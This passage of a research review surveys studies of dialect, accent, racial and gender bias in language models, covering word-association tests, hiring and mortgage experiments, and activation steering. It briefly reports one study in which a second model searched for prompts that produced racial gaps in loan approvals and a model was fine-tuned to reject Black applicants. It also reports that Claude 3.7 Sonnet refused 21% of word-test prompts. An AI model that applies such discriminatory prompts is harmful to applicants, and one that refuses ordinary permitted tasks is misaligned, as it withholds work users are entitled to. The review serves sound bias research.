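Barnhart and colleagues write that the fine-tuning "calcifies" the biases. But it also made the explicit scores harder to change, so the effect is not specific to reactions to dialect. The fine-tuned model may already have written answers close to the preferred ones, leaving DPO less to change. A large average change would also not necessarily mean less prejudice. If every adjective's score rises by 0.175, the gap between "lazy" and "brilliant" stays the same. The result still matters in practice because developers usually fine-tune a model before preference training, but it comes from one base model.

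Unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in this study also had unfavourable explicit associations with African Americans, so the contrast between fair explicit answers and biased implicit ones may not hold for every model. These explicit measurements were noisy because few words name a race directly.

### Training on pairs, and tests of newer models

A more targeted remedy is to train the model on the comparison that raters never see. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues tried this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), after testing Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences.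 By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When the models rated tweets separately, all three favoured standard English on nearly every trait. The gap was moderate for articulation, at about 0.6 to 0.7, and negligible for determination. When a model rated both versions of a tweet together, the gaps usually grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. A recruiter who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than tests that rate one text at a time would predict.

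Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues ran a different test, in which they named a race and showed no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet already in dialect. The increase also depended on the setting. When the models rated tweets separately, the label slightly reduced the bias in Llama and DeepSeek.

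To reduce the bias, the researchers fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. This narrowed the gap between the two versions' scores for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, though the paper is inconsistent about which traits improved. In side-by-side ratings, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, so the benefit of fine-tuning on separate ratings did not reliably carry over even to the same traits in a slightly different format. Instructing the models to be fair reduced bias in many cases, sometimes more than fine-tuning did, but the results varied with the wording and from run to run.

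Other recent work confirms that newer models treat AAE differently, although much of it measures something other than prejudice. Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* that almost all the models they tested, including GPT, Claude and Llama models, handled reasoning questions in AAE significantly less fairly and reliably. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* that six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion weights were more likely to continue in standard English than in AAE, even after text in AAE. They propose steering the models' internal activity to correct this.

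*The Dialect Tax* looked for the stage at which such differences arise. Part of the gap between dialects comes from the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. Bypassing the usual word pieces narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the rest must lie in the learned weights. The study found that both pretraining and post-training add to the gap. In base models, a text in AAE and its standard English equivalent called for less similar changes to the weights than two unrelated standard English texts did, which may help explain why training on one variety does not automatically carry over to the other.

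AAE and standard American English differ in both racial association and social prestige, so comparing only these two cannot separate the effects of race and prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. Since people associate both with Black speakers, a gap between them would point to prestige more than race. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they gave ten open-weight models 260 groups of sentences, matched in meaning within each group, and asked them to judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Over half a million scored judgements showed that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Dialect prejudice therefore extends beyond the models of 2024, though there is less evidence for the latest commercial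 models than for open ones.

### Accents

Spoken language adds accent bias, in which a system serves people worse or judges them differently because of their pronunciation. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 prominent speech-recognition systems from 2021 to 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. It found lasting gaps between standard and minority varieties, which challenges the assumption that larger and newer systems will close them.

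Gaps in training data are a more likely cause of transcription errors than of dialect prejudice, because a transcription error reflects a lack of skill rather than a judgement about the speaker. More recordings of neglected accents could help, but developers first have to measure the problem, as the face-analysis companies did after the audits. Developers had used 24 families of tests to evaluate the 16 systems in English. All of them covered mainstream US English, but only seven took different varieties of English into account.

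Models that answer spoken questions directly can also react to an accent even when they understand the words. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on several open-ended tasks and found the most accent bias when they gave advice and the least when they reviewed job candidates. The models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings (correlation 0.76), but that set had only 24 speakers.

The effects can be small. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model judged the answers that three speech models gave to people with different accents. When it picked the best and worst answers from groups, the results for each accent did not differ significantly from those for mainstream US English. The gaps were clearer within individual models, one of which scored 0.59 points lower on helpfulness for an Eastern European accent than for a southern British one. Another model's scores varied by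 only 0.14 points across accents. In 88% of paired comparisons the answers were equally respectful, so a check for rude or condescending language would have missed most of the difference in helpfulness.

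## Word-association tests before and after alignment

Human-feedback training made GPT-3.5's direct statements about Black people fairer but had no clear effect on its reactions to dialect. Word-association tests use much shorter prompts to measure the same kind of gap between direct and indirect responses. One team tested a base model and its aligned version this way and found that alignment nearly eliminated bias in direct answers but increased it in word pairings. However, the test's labels were "black" and "white", which are also colours, so the increase may not be about race.

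### Sorting words between two groups

In the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists have used since 1998, people sort words and faces as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Many are quicker when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the test for chatbots by replacing reaction times with choices. The model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two labels next to each.

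Suppose the labels are "black" and "white" and the list contains eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. The score is

bias = (pleasant share of the words labelled "white") + (unpleasant share of the words labelled "black") − 1

If the model labels six pleasant and two unpleasant words "white" and the rest "black", it scores 6/8 + 6/8 − 1 = 0.5. Random labelling averages 0, and a score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype. In one answer the researchers published, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black".

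Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on direct tests. When a question gave too little information to tell which person was at fault, for example, it correctly answered that this was unclear in 98% of cases. Racial bias was strongest with the labels "black" and "white", weaker with African and Arab names, and absent with Asian and Hispanic names.

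The researchers also had the models make decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. When GPT-4 did a word test and a related decision in the same prompt, each additional point of bias on the word test multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, so raising the score from 0 to 1 would turn even odds into a probability of 73%.

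This link may be weaker in ordinary use. The decision tasks deliberately mirrored the word tests, and the model made each decision with its own word pairings in the conversation, so it may have stayed consistent with them. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time instead of choosing between two.

A high score need not reflect an automatic or unconscious association. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) used the test to study a variety of Dutch that arose in cities with many migrants. The models assigned Straattaal and standard Dutch words to names that did or did not suggest a migration background. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. Forty Dutch speakers who took a version of the test averaged 0.84, and in 100 of their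 160 attempts they sorted every word according to the stereotype. The researchers suspect that people noticed the two categories and deliberately applied a rule. The score also combines prejudice with knowledge, since many Straattaal words come from migrant communities' languages.

### The same model before and after alignment

All eight of the models Bai and colleagues tested had already gone through alignment, so the researchers could not tell how alignment had affected the word pairings. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues, including Bai, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. They wrote 9,232 prompts, pairing each implicit prompt with an explicit one of similar length and wording. An implicit prompt might list a Walkman and a grenade and ask the model to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. The matching explicit prompt asks whether the model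 agrees that black is more related to the grenade and white to the Walkman. Other prompts contrast pleasant with unpleasant words, or innocence with guilt.

On the explicit prompts, where an unbiased model should score about 0%, biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the aligned one. On the implicit prompts, where random choice gives 50%, the base model paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time, and the aligned model did so 91.4% of the time.

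The rise does not necessarily mean that the association became stronger. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, and each implicit prompt allowed only two pairings, so a model that preferred the stereotypical pairing by just 51% to 49% every time would score 100%. Base models are also worse at following instructions, and a model that partly ignores a question will score closer to chance. The base model's 49.6% on the explicit prompts is about what it would get by agreeing or disagreeing at random. Its 64.1% on the implicit prompts suggests that it already had some association, which alignment may have made it express more consistently.

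### The race-blindness account

Sun and colleagues argue instead that the aligned model represents "black" and "white" as colours when a prompt does not make clear whether they refer to race. The safeguards it learned against racial stereotypes then do not activate. They compare this to people who avoid mentioning race and so overlook discrimination.

They tested the idea with activation patching in the smaller Llama 3 8B. The model answered a question about whether the word "something" refers to race or colour. The researchers replaced its internal activity at "something" with activity saved from "black" or "white" in a word test, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

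race-blind score = Δ*P*(colour) − Δ*P*(race)

The score is the change in the probability of "colour" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over all the layers from which activity was taken. If patching raises the probability of "colour" by 0.15 and lowers that of "race" by 0.04, the score is 0.19, which suggests that the word stood for a colour. A negative score suggests that it stood for a race. The table shows the results for implicit prompts.

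| Labels in the word test | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", "purely as colors" | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The aligned model represented the ambiguous labels almost exactly as it did when the prompt told it to treat them as colours. When given names instead, it clearly represented race. This is good evidence for the first half of the account.

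The comparison with the base model is less convincing. Sun and colleagues interpret its near-zero scores as awareness of both meanings, but it also scored near zero for names like DeShawn, which have no colour meaning. The base model may have been bad at answering the question about "something", in which case its scores are weak evidence of how it represented the words.

In a second method, the models described their own internal activity in words. On implicit prompts, the aligned model's descriptions mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model's. They also mentioned race 60% less often on explicit prompts, where alignment had made the 70B model's answers much fairer. A model that represents race less is therefore not always more biased.

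The researchers then used steering to change how the aligned 8B model represented the labels. They saved its activity on "black" and "white" in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted it for the activity on the same words during the word test. The rate of stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and for weapons from 90% to 57.5%. Substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect from about layer 18 onwards.

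This is causal evidence that how the model represents the two words affects its pairings. It is weaker evidence for the claim about safeguards, which the researchers did not measure directly. The 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. If representing race triggers safeguards, prompts that asked directly about the association should have triggered them more reliably. The paper also reports no control that inserted activity unrelated to race, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the early layers.

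Fine-tuning had a larger effect than steering. Sun and colleagues trained the 8B model on 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" received answers about race. Stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. When they trained only the early layers, biased answers to explicit prompts also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5%. But at least some of the training answers discussed discrimination as well as race, including one about Black and white employees experiencing workplace policies differently because of "corporate bias". The model may have learned to check for unfairness, which would reduce bias regardless of how it had represented the words before.

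### Is it bias about race or about colour?

If the aligned model treats the labels as colours, its score of 91.4% may mostly measure colour symbolism. English speakers associate black with mourning and wrongdoing, and many guns are black. When the prompt told the aligned 70B model to consider the words "purely as colors", it scored 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. When the labels were names, which clearly refer to people, it scored 38.5% (95% confidence interval 33.7% to 43.2%). It therefore slightly favoured Black names, giving the negative word to the white name more often. On this reading, alignment made the model apply colour symbolism more consistently.

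Sun and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever produced it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the preprint of Bai and colleagues' study, includes a model's answer that labels "criminal" and "perpetrator" as black and "innocent" as white. A reader could reasonably find that offensive even if the model had represented only colours. This definition is useful for judging what a chatbot should say, but it does not make the score a good measure of how the model would treat Black people.

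They could also reply that the two meanings are hard to separate. If negative statements about Black people influenced what the model learned about the word "black", the association is partly racial even when the model represents the word as a colour. They leave the origin of the association to future work on pretraining.

Colour symbolism cannot explain all the racial bias in aligned models. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* that, in a medical version of the test, GPT-4o scored 0.997 for linking African American patients with words like "non-compliant" and white patients with words like "compliant". These words have little to do with colour, so colour symbolism probably does not explain the result. The result also counts against race blindness as a general explanation, because the safeguards did not prevent the bias even though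 the prompt made race obvious. Oldenhof and colleagues likewise found that naming the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds raised the models' bias scores by 0.36 on average, although it made no difference to people's scores.

Two changes to Sun and colleagues' prompts, each tested on both the base and the aligned model, would help show whether ambiguity explains the increase in bias. The researchers could replace "black" and "white" with "African American" and "European American" and keep everything else the same. If alignment still increased the bias, ambiguity could not be the reason. If alignment reduced it, the original increase was probably about colour. They could also keep the ambiguous labels but use stereotypes with no link to colour, such as "musical", which appeared in the 2012 survey of American stereotypes. Racial bias should produce a preference there, but colour symbolism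 should not. To test the claim about safeguards, they could identify the internal activity that precedes refusals of racist requests, then check whether steering the model towards race increases that activity.

### When models reason before answering

Sun and colleagues' account suggests that a model might do better if it had a chance to notice the racial meaning. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word test to four model families with and without such reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times per condition. The table shows the average bias scores.

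| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores for GPT and Claude but not for Gemini or Llama. The GPT comparison uses two different models, so something other than reasoning could explain part of the difference. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers switched reasoning on or off in the same model. Llama had no such setting, so they asked it to think step by step.

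Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear near good or bad things. Reasoning did not significantly change how any of the models paired these words, so it does not seem to suppress associations in general. A better explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply values it learned in alignment, and that developers had trained these values differently. This would also explain why Claude's score fell so far without any change to its weights.

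The effect also depended on the stereotype. Reasoning reduced bias most when the test paired race with guilt, and least when it paired "dark" and "light" skin tones with unpleasant and pleasant words. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to race, whereas "black" next to "criminal" is more obviously about race. That fits the idea that models correct a racial stereotype when they detect it, but it also suggests that some of these tests may partly measure associations with colour rather than race.

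Asking a model to review its answer has given mixed results. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT assigned words to "Sara" or "John" and immediately pointed out the bias when asked how it might be wrong. But GPT-4 mostly failed to detect the bias in its own decisions when Bai and colleagues asked it to check them.

### Extra reasoning for counter-stereotypical pairings

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much reasoning a task required instead of which pairing the model preferred. In one condition, they told a model to put men with career and women with family, then asked where "Steve" belonged. In the other, they reversed the rule. They counted the reasoning tokens, the pieces of text the model produced before answering, much as psychologists measure reaction times.

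Across ten word-association tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more reasoning tokens when the pairing rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B showed the same tendency in most tests. But the models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the increase is not specific to prejudice. It probably occurs with any rule that conflicts with familiar patterns in text.

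Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in the race and gender tests, using more tokens for the stereotypical pairings. It discussed bias far more often than the other models and mentioned the "IAT" in 16% of its reasoning. It also refused 21% of the prompts. Of its refusals, 84% came in the stereotypical condition, while 85% of o3-mini's came in the counter-stereotypical condition. Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main comparison, so the length of refusals does not explain the token counts. They attribute the differences between the models to how the companies aligned them, but could not test this.

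These results are compatible with Apsel and Jones's. A model may need more reasoning to reach a fair answer that goes against a stereotype, just as a person may take longer to do an unfamiliar task correctly. Token counts can reveal an association, but not whether it will affect the decision.

### Clinical stereotypes

Results for reasoning have been less encouraging in medical tests. Jia and colleagues wrote 24 word tests about patients, doctors and treatments, and ran each one 50 times on ten models. The average bias score was 0.38, and the highest was 0.61, for race. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model. The abstract says that reasoning did not significantly reduce bias, although the reasoning model's average was about a third lower. Some of its written reasoning justified a biased choice with the claim that a group had historically been less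 compliant.

Other remedies worked better in some cases. An instruction to be fair reduced GPT-4o's average score by 0.262. The same instruction lowered DeepSeek-V3's score for patient race from 0.945 to 0.048, but its average reduction across all tests was not statistically significant. When GPT-4o reviewed and corrected DeepSeek-V3's pairings, the average score fell by 0.474.

The study's evidence about decisions is harder to use. Jia and colleagues conclude that stronger associations predict discriminatory decisions, but all their reported odds ratios are below 1, which indicates the opposite. They suggest that strong associations trigger safety filters, though an error in coding the answers could produce the same pattern. The averages also show that word tests can be a poor guide to decisions. In the health insurance test, GPT-4o's association bias was at or near the maximum, but its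 decision bias was −0.16, slightly in the opposite direction.

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to medical education. The researchers asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to invent patients in the United States, each with one of 18 conditions, and collected 36,000 cases. For each condition, they compared the patients' race and sex with published US figures. If 40% of real patients with a disease are Black and 60% of the invented ones are, the model over-represents Black patients by 20 percentage points.

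The median over-representation of Black patients was 44 points for o3-mini and 31 points for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study found 15 points for GPT-4, which does not reason before answering. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* recounts an extreme case from that study. When asked for a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time. The comparison between GPT-4 and the newer models is only rough, because Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts.

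A model can exaggerate a real difference by choosing a typical patient every time. Suppose a disease is twice as common among Black people as among white people. A model that has learned only which group has the higher rate may make every patient Black, even if most patients are white because the white population is larger. Docking and colleagues read the reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's cases and found that it described a disease as "more prevalent in" some group without referring to any actual rates.

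Reasoning reduced bias in some word tests but apparently not in the invented cases, perhaps because the two tasks draw on different things the model has learned. A word test about race and guilt has no factual answer, so a model that reasons about it may rely mostly on having learned that the pairing is offensive. When it invents a patient, the most relevant thing it learned may be a medical fact that points towards the stereotype. Reasoning can make either more influential, depending on the task and on how the developer trained the model. Docking and colleagues suggest telling the model to follow the published rates, or showing it the cases it has already written so that it can vary the next one, but they tested neither remedy.

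## Hiring and other decisions: fair answers from biased internal representations

Word tests can be a poor guide to a model's decisions, so some researchers test the decisions directly. They give a model two copies of an application that differ only in the applicant's name. Several models treat both applicants alike in a simple test but favour one in a more realistic one. In other tests, the model's answers are equal but its internal activity still differs by race or gender. It is harder to establish whether that difference amounts to bias than some of the studies suggest.

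### Realistic details bring the bias back

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real CVs from IT workers. They varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether the candidate should get an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. In the simple version of the test, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were about 2 percentage points or less.

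The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points, and three of Google's open Gemma models also became biased. The largest differences in interview rates were about 12 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

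Small changes to the task had large effects. When the three commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The anti-bias prompts that Sivakumar and colleagues tried on pronouns were similarly unreliable across models.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. The model's written justifications never mentioned race or gender. In one pair of CVs that were identical except for the name, it called "Tamika Williams" worth interviewing for her 20 years of experience, despite some formatting problems, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly because of the formatting.

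Part of the increase may come from how selective the models were. Mistral accepted 86.9% of candidates in the simple test and 39.7% in the realistic one. If a model scores each candidate and adds a small fixed amount for a Black-sounding name, the name changes the decision only for candidates near the cut-off. Few candidates are near it when almost everyone passes, so such a test can hide a real bias. If the scores follow a bell curve, this change in selectivity would widen a 2-point gap to about 3.6 points. Most of the rise to 11 points must therefore have another cause.

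Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but when they deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same size. The bias also appeared with details from General Motors and the software company Palantir. However, the tests lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real recruiter would use, and all the CVs came from one industry.

### Editing out race and gender

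As an alternative to instructions, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal activity of the four open models. They first found a direction *u* for race by subtracting average activities, as in steering. The texts they used were short invented scenarios about Black and white people from an earlier study, not the CVs. While the model read a CV, they replaced its activity *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

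Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the amount of activity along the race direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white candidates average 6 on this direction and Black candidates average 2, then *b* is 4, and the edit sets every candidate's value to 4 without changing activity in other directions. The researchers did this for race and gender at every word and every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the researchers replaced names with an alumni network that suggested race. The models had favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. An edit using a direction learned from unrelated scenarios largely removed this preference, so the models were probably responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.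 Less information about race made these hiring decisions fairer, whereas Sun and colleagues had attributed biased word pairings to a model representing race too little.

The table shows the side effects. The second column shows the change in MMLU score, in percentage points, and the last two show the share of candidates accepted in the realistic test. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

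| Model | MMLU | Accepted before edit | Accepted after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Moving everyone to the midpoint should leave the overall acceptance rate roughly where it was. Gemma 3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points, which suggests that the edit changed more than the influence of race and gender. Editing also requires access to a model's internal activity, which employers who use a commercial model over the internet normally don't have. For them, realistic testing before use is more practical.

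### Which stage of training favoured Black and female candidates?

Human employers have tended to discriminate in the other direction on race. In a pooled analysis of field experiments, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants. A model that had only absorbed employers' habits from its pretraining text should therefore favour white candidates. Post-training may have produced the opposite result by penalising answers that disadvantaged Black people or women, and overcorrecting. But pretraining text also includes many arguments for hiring more women and minorities, so the direction of the bias doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

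The direction of hiring bias has changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. The researchers suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. That is plausible, but companies also changed their pretraining data over the same period, and one model is weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

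Comparing base models with their post-trained versions is a better test. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten such pairs, using CVs that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Post-training increased the advantage of female candidates by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

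The base models, however, barely responded to anything in the CVs. Post-training also increased the weight of education, experience and other qualifications by 235% to 352%. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only 1.1 to 1.5 times, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the fivefold increase may therefore have occurred because the models began to choose consistently, which would magnify any preference they already had.

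*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten other pairs of base and post-trained models, using names to signal race and gender. On average, post-training moved decisions towards Black and female applicants by only 1.1 to 1.5 points. Nearly all of the change for race came from two models. The base version of Gemma 3 chose Black applicants 7.1 points less often than white ones, and post-training reduced this gap to 0.2 points. In IBM's Granite 4, post-training turned a 6.5-point disadvantage for Black applicants into a 1-point advantage. In these two models, post-training mostly removed a bias against Black applicants rather than creating one in their favour.

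Post-training changed age bias most clearly, making the model less favourable to applicants over 45 relative to those under 35 in eight of the ten pairs. Across OLMo 3's checkpoints, the age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's use of qualifications. Developers probably did not intend this, so post-training can apparently shift a hiring bias without anyone deliberately rewarding it.

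*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. If post-training had simply taught the models to favour women, they should have recommended higher pay for her too. The models may have learned separate patterns for hiring and for pay, perhaps at different stages of training.

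Post-training probably contributes to the preference for Black and female candidates, but no study has shown that it is the main source of the gaps in the realistic tests. To find out, researchers could take an open model such as OLMo 3 and run the realistic test before and after each stage of post-training. They would need to give the base model a few worked examples so that it responded to qualifications. They could then repeat post-training without the training examples about race and gender. If this removed a gap that had arisen in post-training, those training examples would be the likely cause.

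### Equal mortgage approvals from unequal activity

Other models pass the output test but still represent race internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), the Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the Black applicants and 27.27% of the white ones. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white applicant in 12 and the Black applicant in 10.

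Inside the model, the researchers measured the average difference at each layer *l*:

*μ*ₗ = average of (*h*ₗ for the Black applicant − *h*ₗ for the white applicant)

Here *h*ₗ is the activity at the last word of the prompt, just before the model answers. The length of *μ*ₗ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it in a final safeguard.

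The measurements don't establish either conclusion. All activity in such a model tends to grow from layer to layer. The difference grew in absolute size between layers 24 and 46, but it was about 1% of total activity at both. Models of this type also rescale their activity just before producing an answer, which could explain the final drop even if there is no safeguard.

To test whether the information could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of the difference *μ*ₗ to the model's activity. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 changed nearly all of 32 approvals for white applicants to denials, but doing so in earlier or later layers had little effect. Adding only ten times the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed all 32 approvals. They take this as evidence that the information in late layers is still relevant to the decision. But the difference from layer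 46 is also much larger, so the same multiple changes the model's activity more.

The effect was asymmetric. Pushing denied Black applicants in the opposite direction rarely produced approvals. This might mean that the model links Black names with denial more strongly than white names with approval, or that disrupting the model tends to make it deny applications, whatever the direction of the push. Pushing approved Black applicants towards white names would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper describes that condition inconsistently. In Qwen2.5 14B the asymmetry was reversed, and steering had the most effect on decisions about Black applicants. Llama 3.1 8B often stopped giving either of the two permitted answers, so its results provide little evidence about race.

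As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the steering with differences between names of the same race. This had much less effect, which shows that the effect depends on which names are compared. But the same-race differences were also smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a smaller steering vector. A random vector with the same length as *μ*ₗ would be a fairer control.

If the difference is about 1% of the model's activity, a push of 40 times the difference is about 40%, far more than any name would produce. Swapping a white name for a Black one in a real application adds, on average, exactly one *μ*ₗ. The researchers had already made this swap 1,500 times in their output test, and the decision changed in 22 cases, with no clear lean toward either group. The steering shows that Gemma 3 could be made to use this information, but it did not measurably use it in these mortgage decisions.

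Tripathy and Buckmann also had a second language model search for instructions that would produce a racial gap without openly asking for one. In the two most successful of four attempts, approval rates for white applicants were 22 and 28 points higher than for Black applicants. Both sets of instructions told the model to take the applicant's name into account. The other two sets did not mention names and produced gaps of 8 and 2 points. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 of the model's weights to reject Black applicants also produced a large gap. That is a security problem, but weak evidence of a hidden bias, because developers could probably train any model that reads names to discriminate by name.

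### Gender associations after fine-tuning

Mortgage approvals were equal from the start, so they can't show what happens when a developer corrects a visible bias. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, examined three chat models before and after such a correction. They gave each model sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and had it continue the text. For each profession they counted continuations that described a woman (*F*), a man (*M*) or neither (*N*), and calculated

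bias = (*F* − *M*) / (*F* + *M* + *N*)

If 50 of 60 continuations about nurses describe a woman, 4 describe a man and 6 do neither, the score is (50 − 4)/60 = 0.77. In Llama 3.1 8B, continuations about electricians scored −0.90, so nearly all of them described a man. After fine-tuning on more than 12,000 examples from bias tests and related datasets, the score was −0.17.

The model's internal associations changed much less. The researchers measured each profession's position along a gender direction, calculated from pairs such as "woman" and "man". Fine-tuning brought the professions somewhat closer together along this direction, but they were still further apart than along random directions, and in much the same order. When the researchers asked the model for descriptions that reflected the gender roles of an earlier era, the bias returned to about its original level or higher. But a model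 has to know those roles to follow the request, so its answers don't show that it would apply them without being asked.

More ordinary writing tasks gave stronger evidence. Fine-tuning reduced the difference between professions from 0.28 to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, in short reading texts for people learning English, but it brought no improvement in bedtime stories. No one had asked for stereotypes, so the remaining associations evidently still affected what the model wrote. The correction may not have carried over to stories because the fine-tuning examples came mostly from structured tests.

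Bouchouchi and colleagues also removed the gender direction from the model's activity while it wrote. In the original model, this reduced the difference between professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as fine-tuning had. It also significantly reduced the bias in stories. Removing information on ordinary prompts is better evidence than adding 40 times the normal amount, because it tests whether the model was already using that information.

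### Debiased word vectors

Researchers had found the same pattern in much simpler systems based on word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. An influential method of the 2010s measured a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he". It then set that position to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse".

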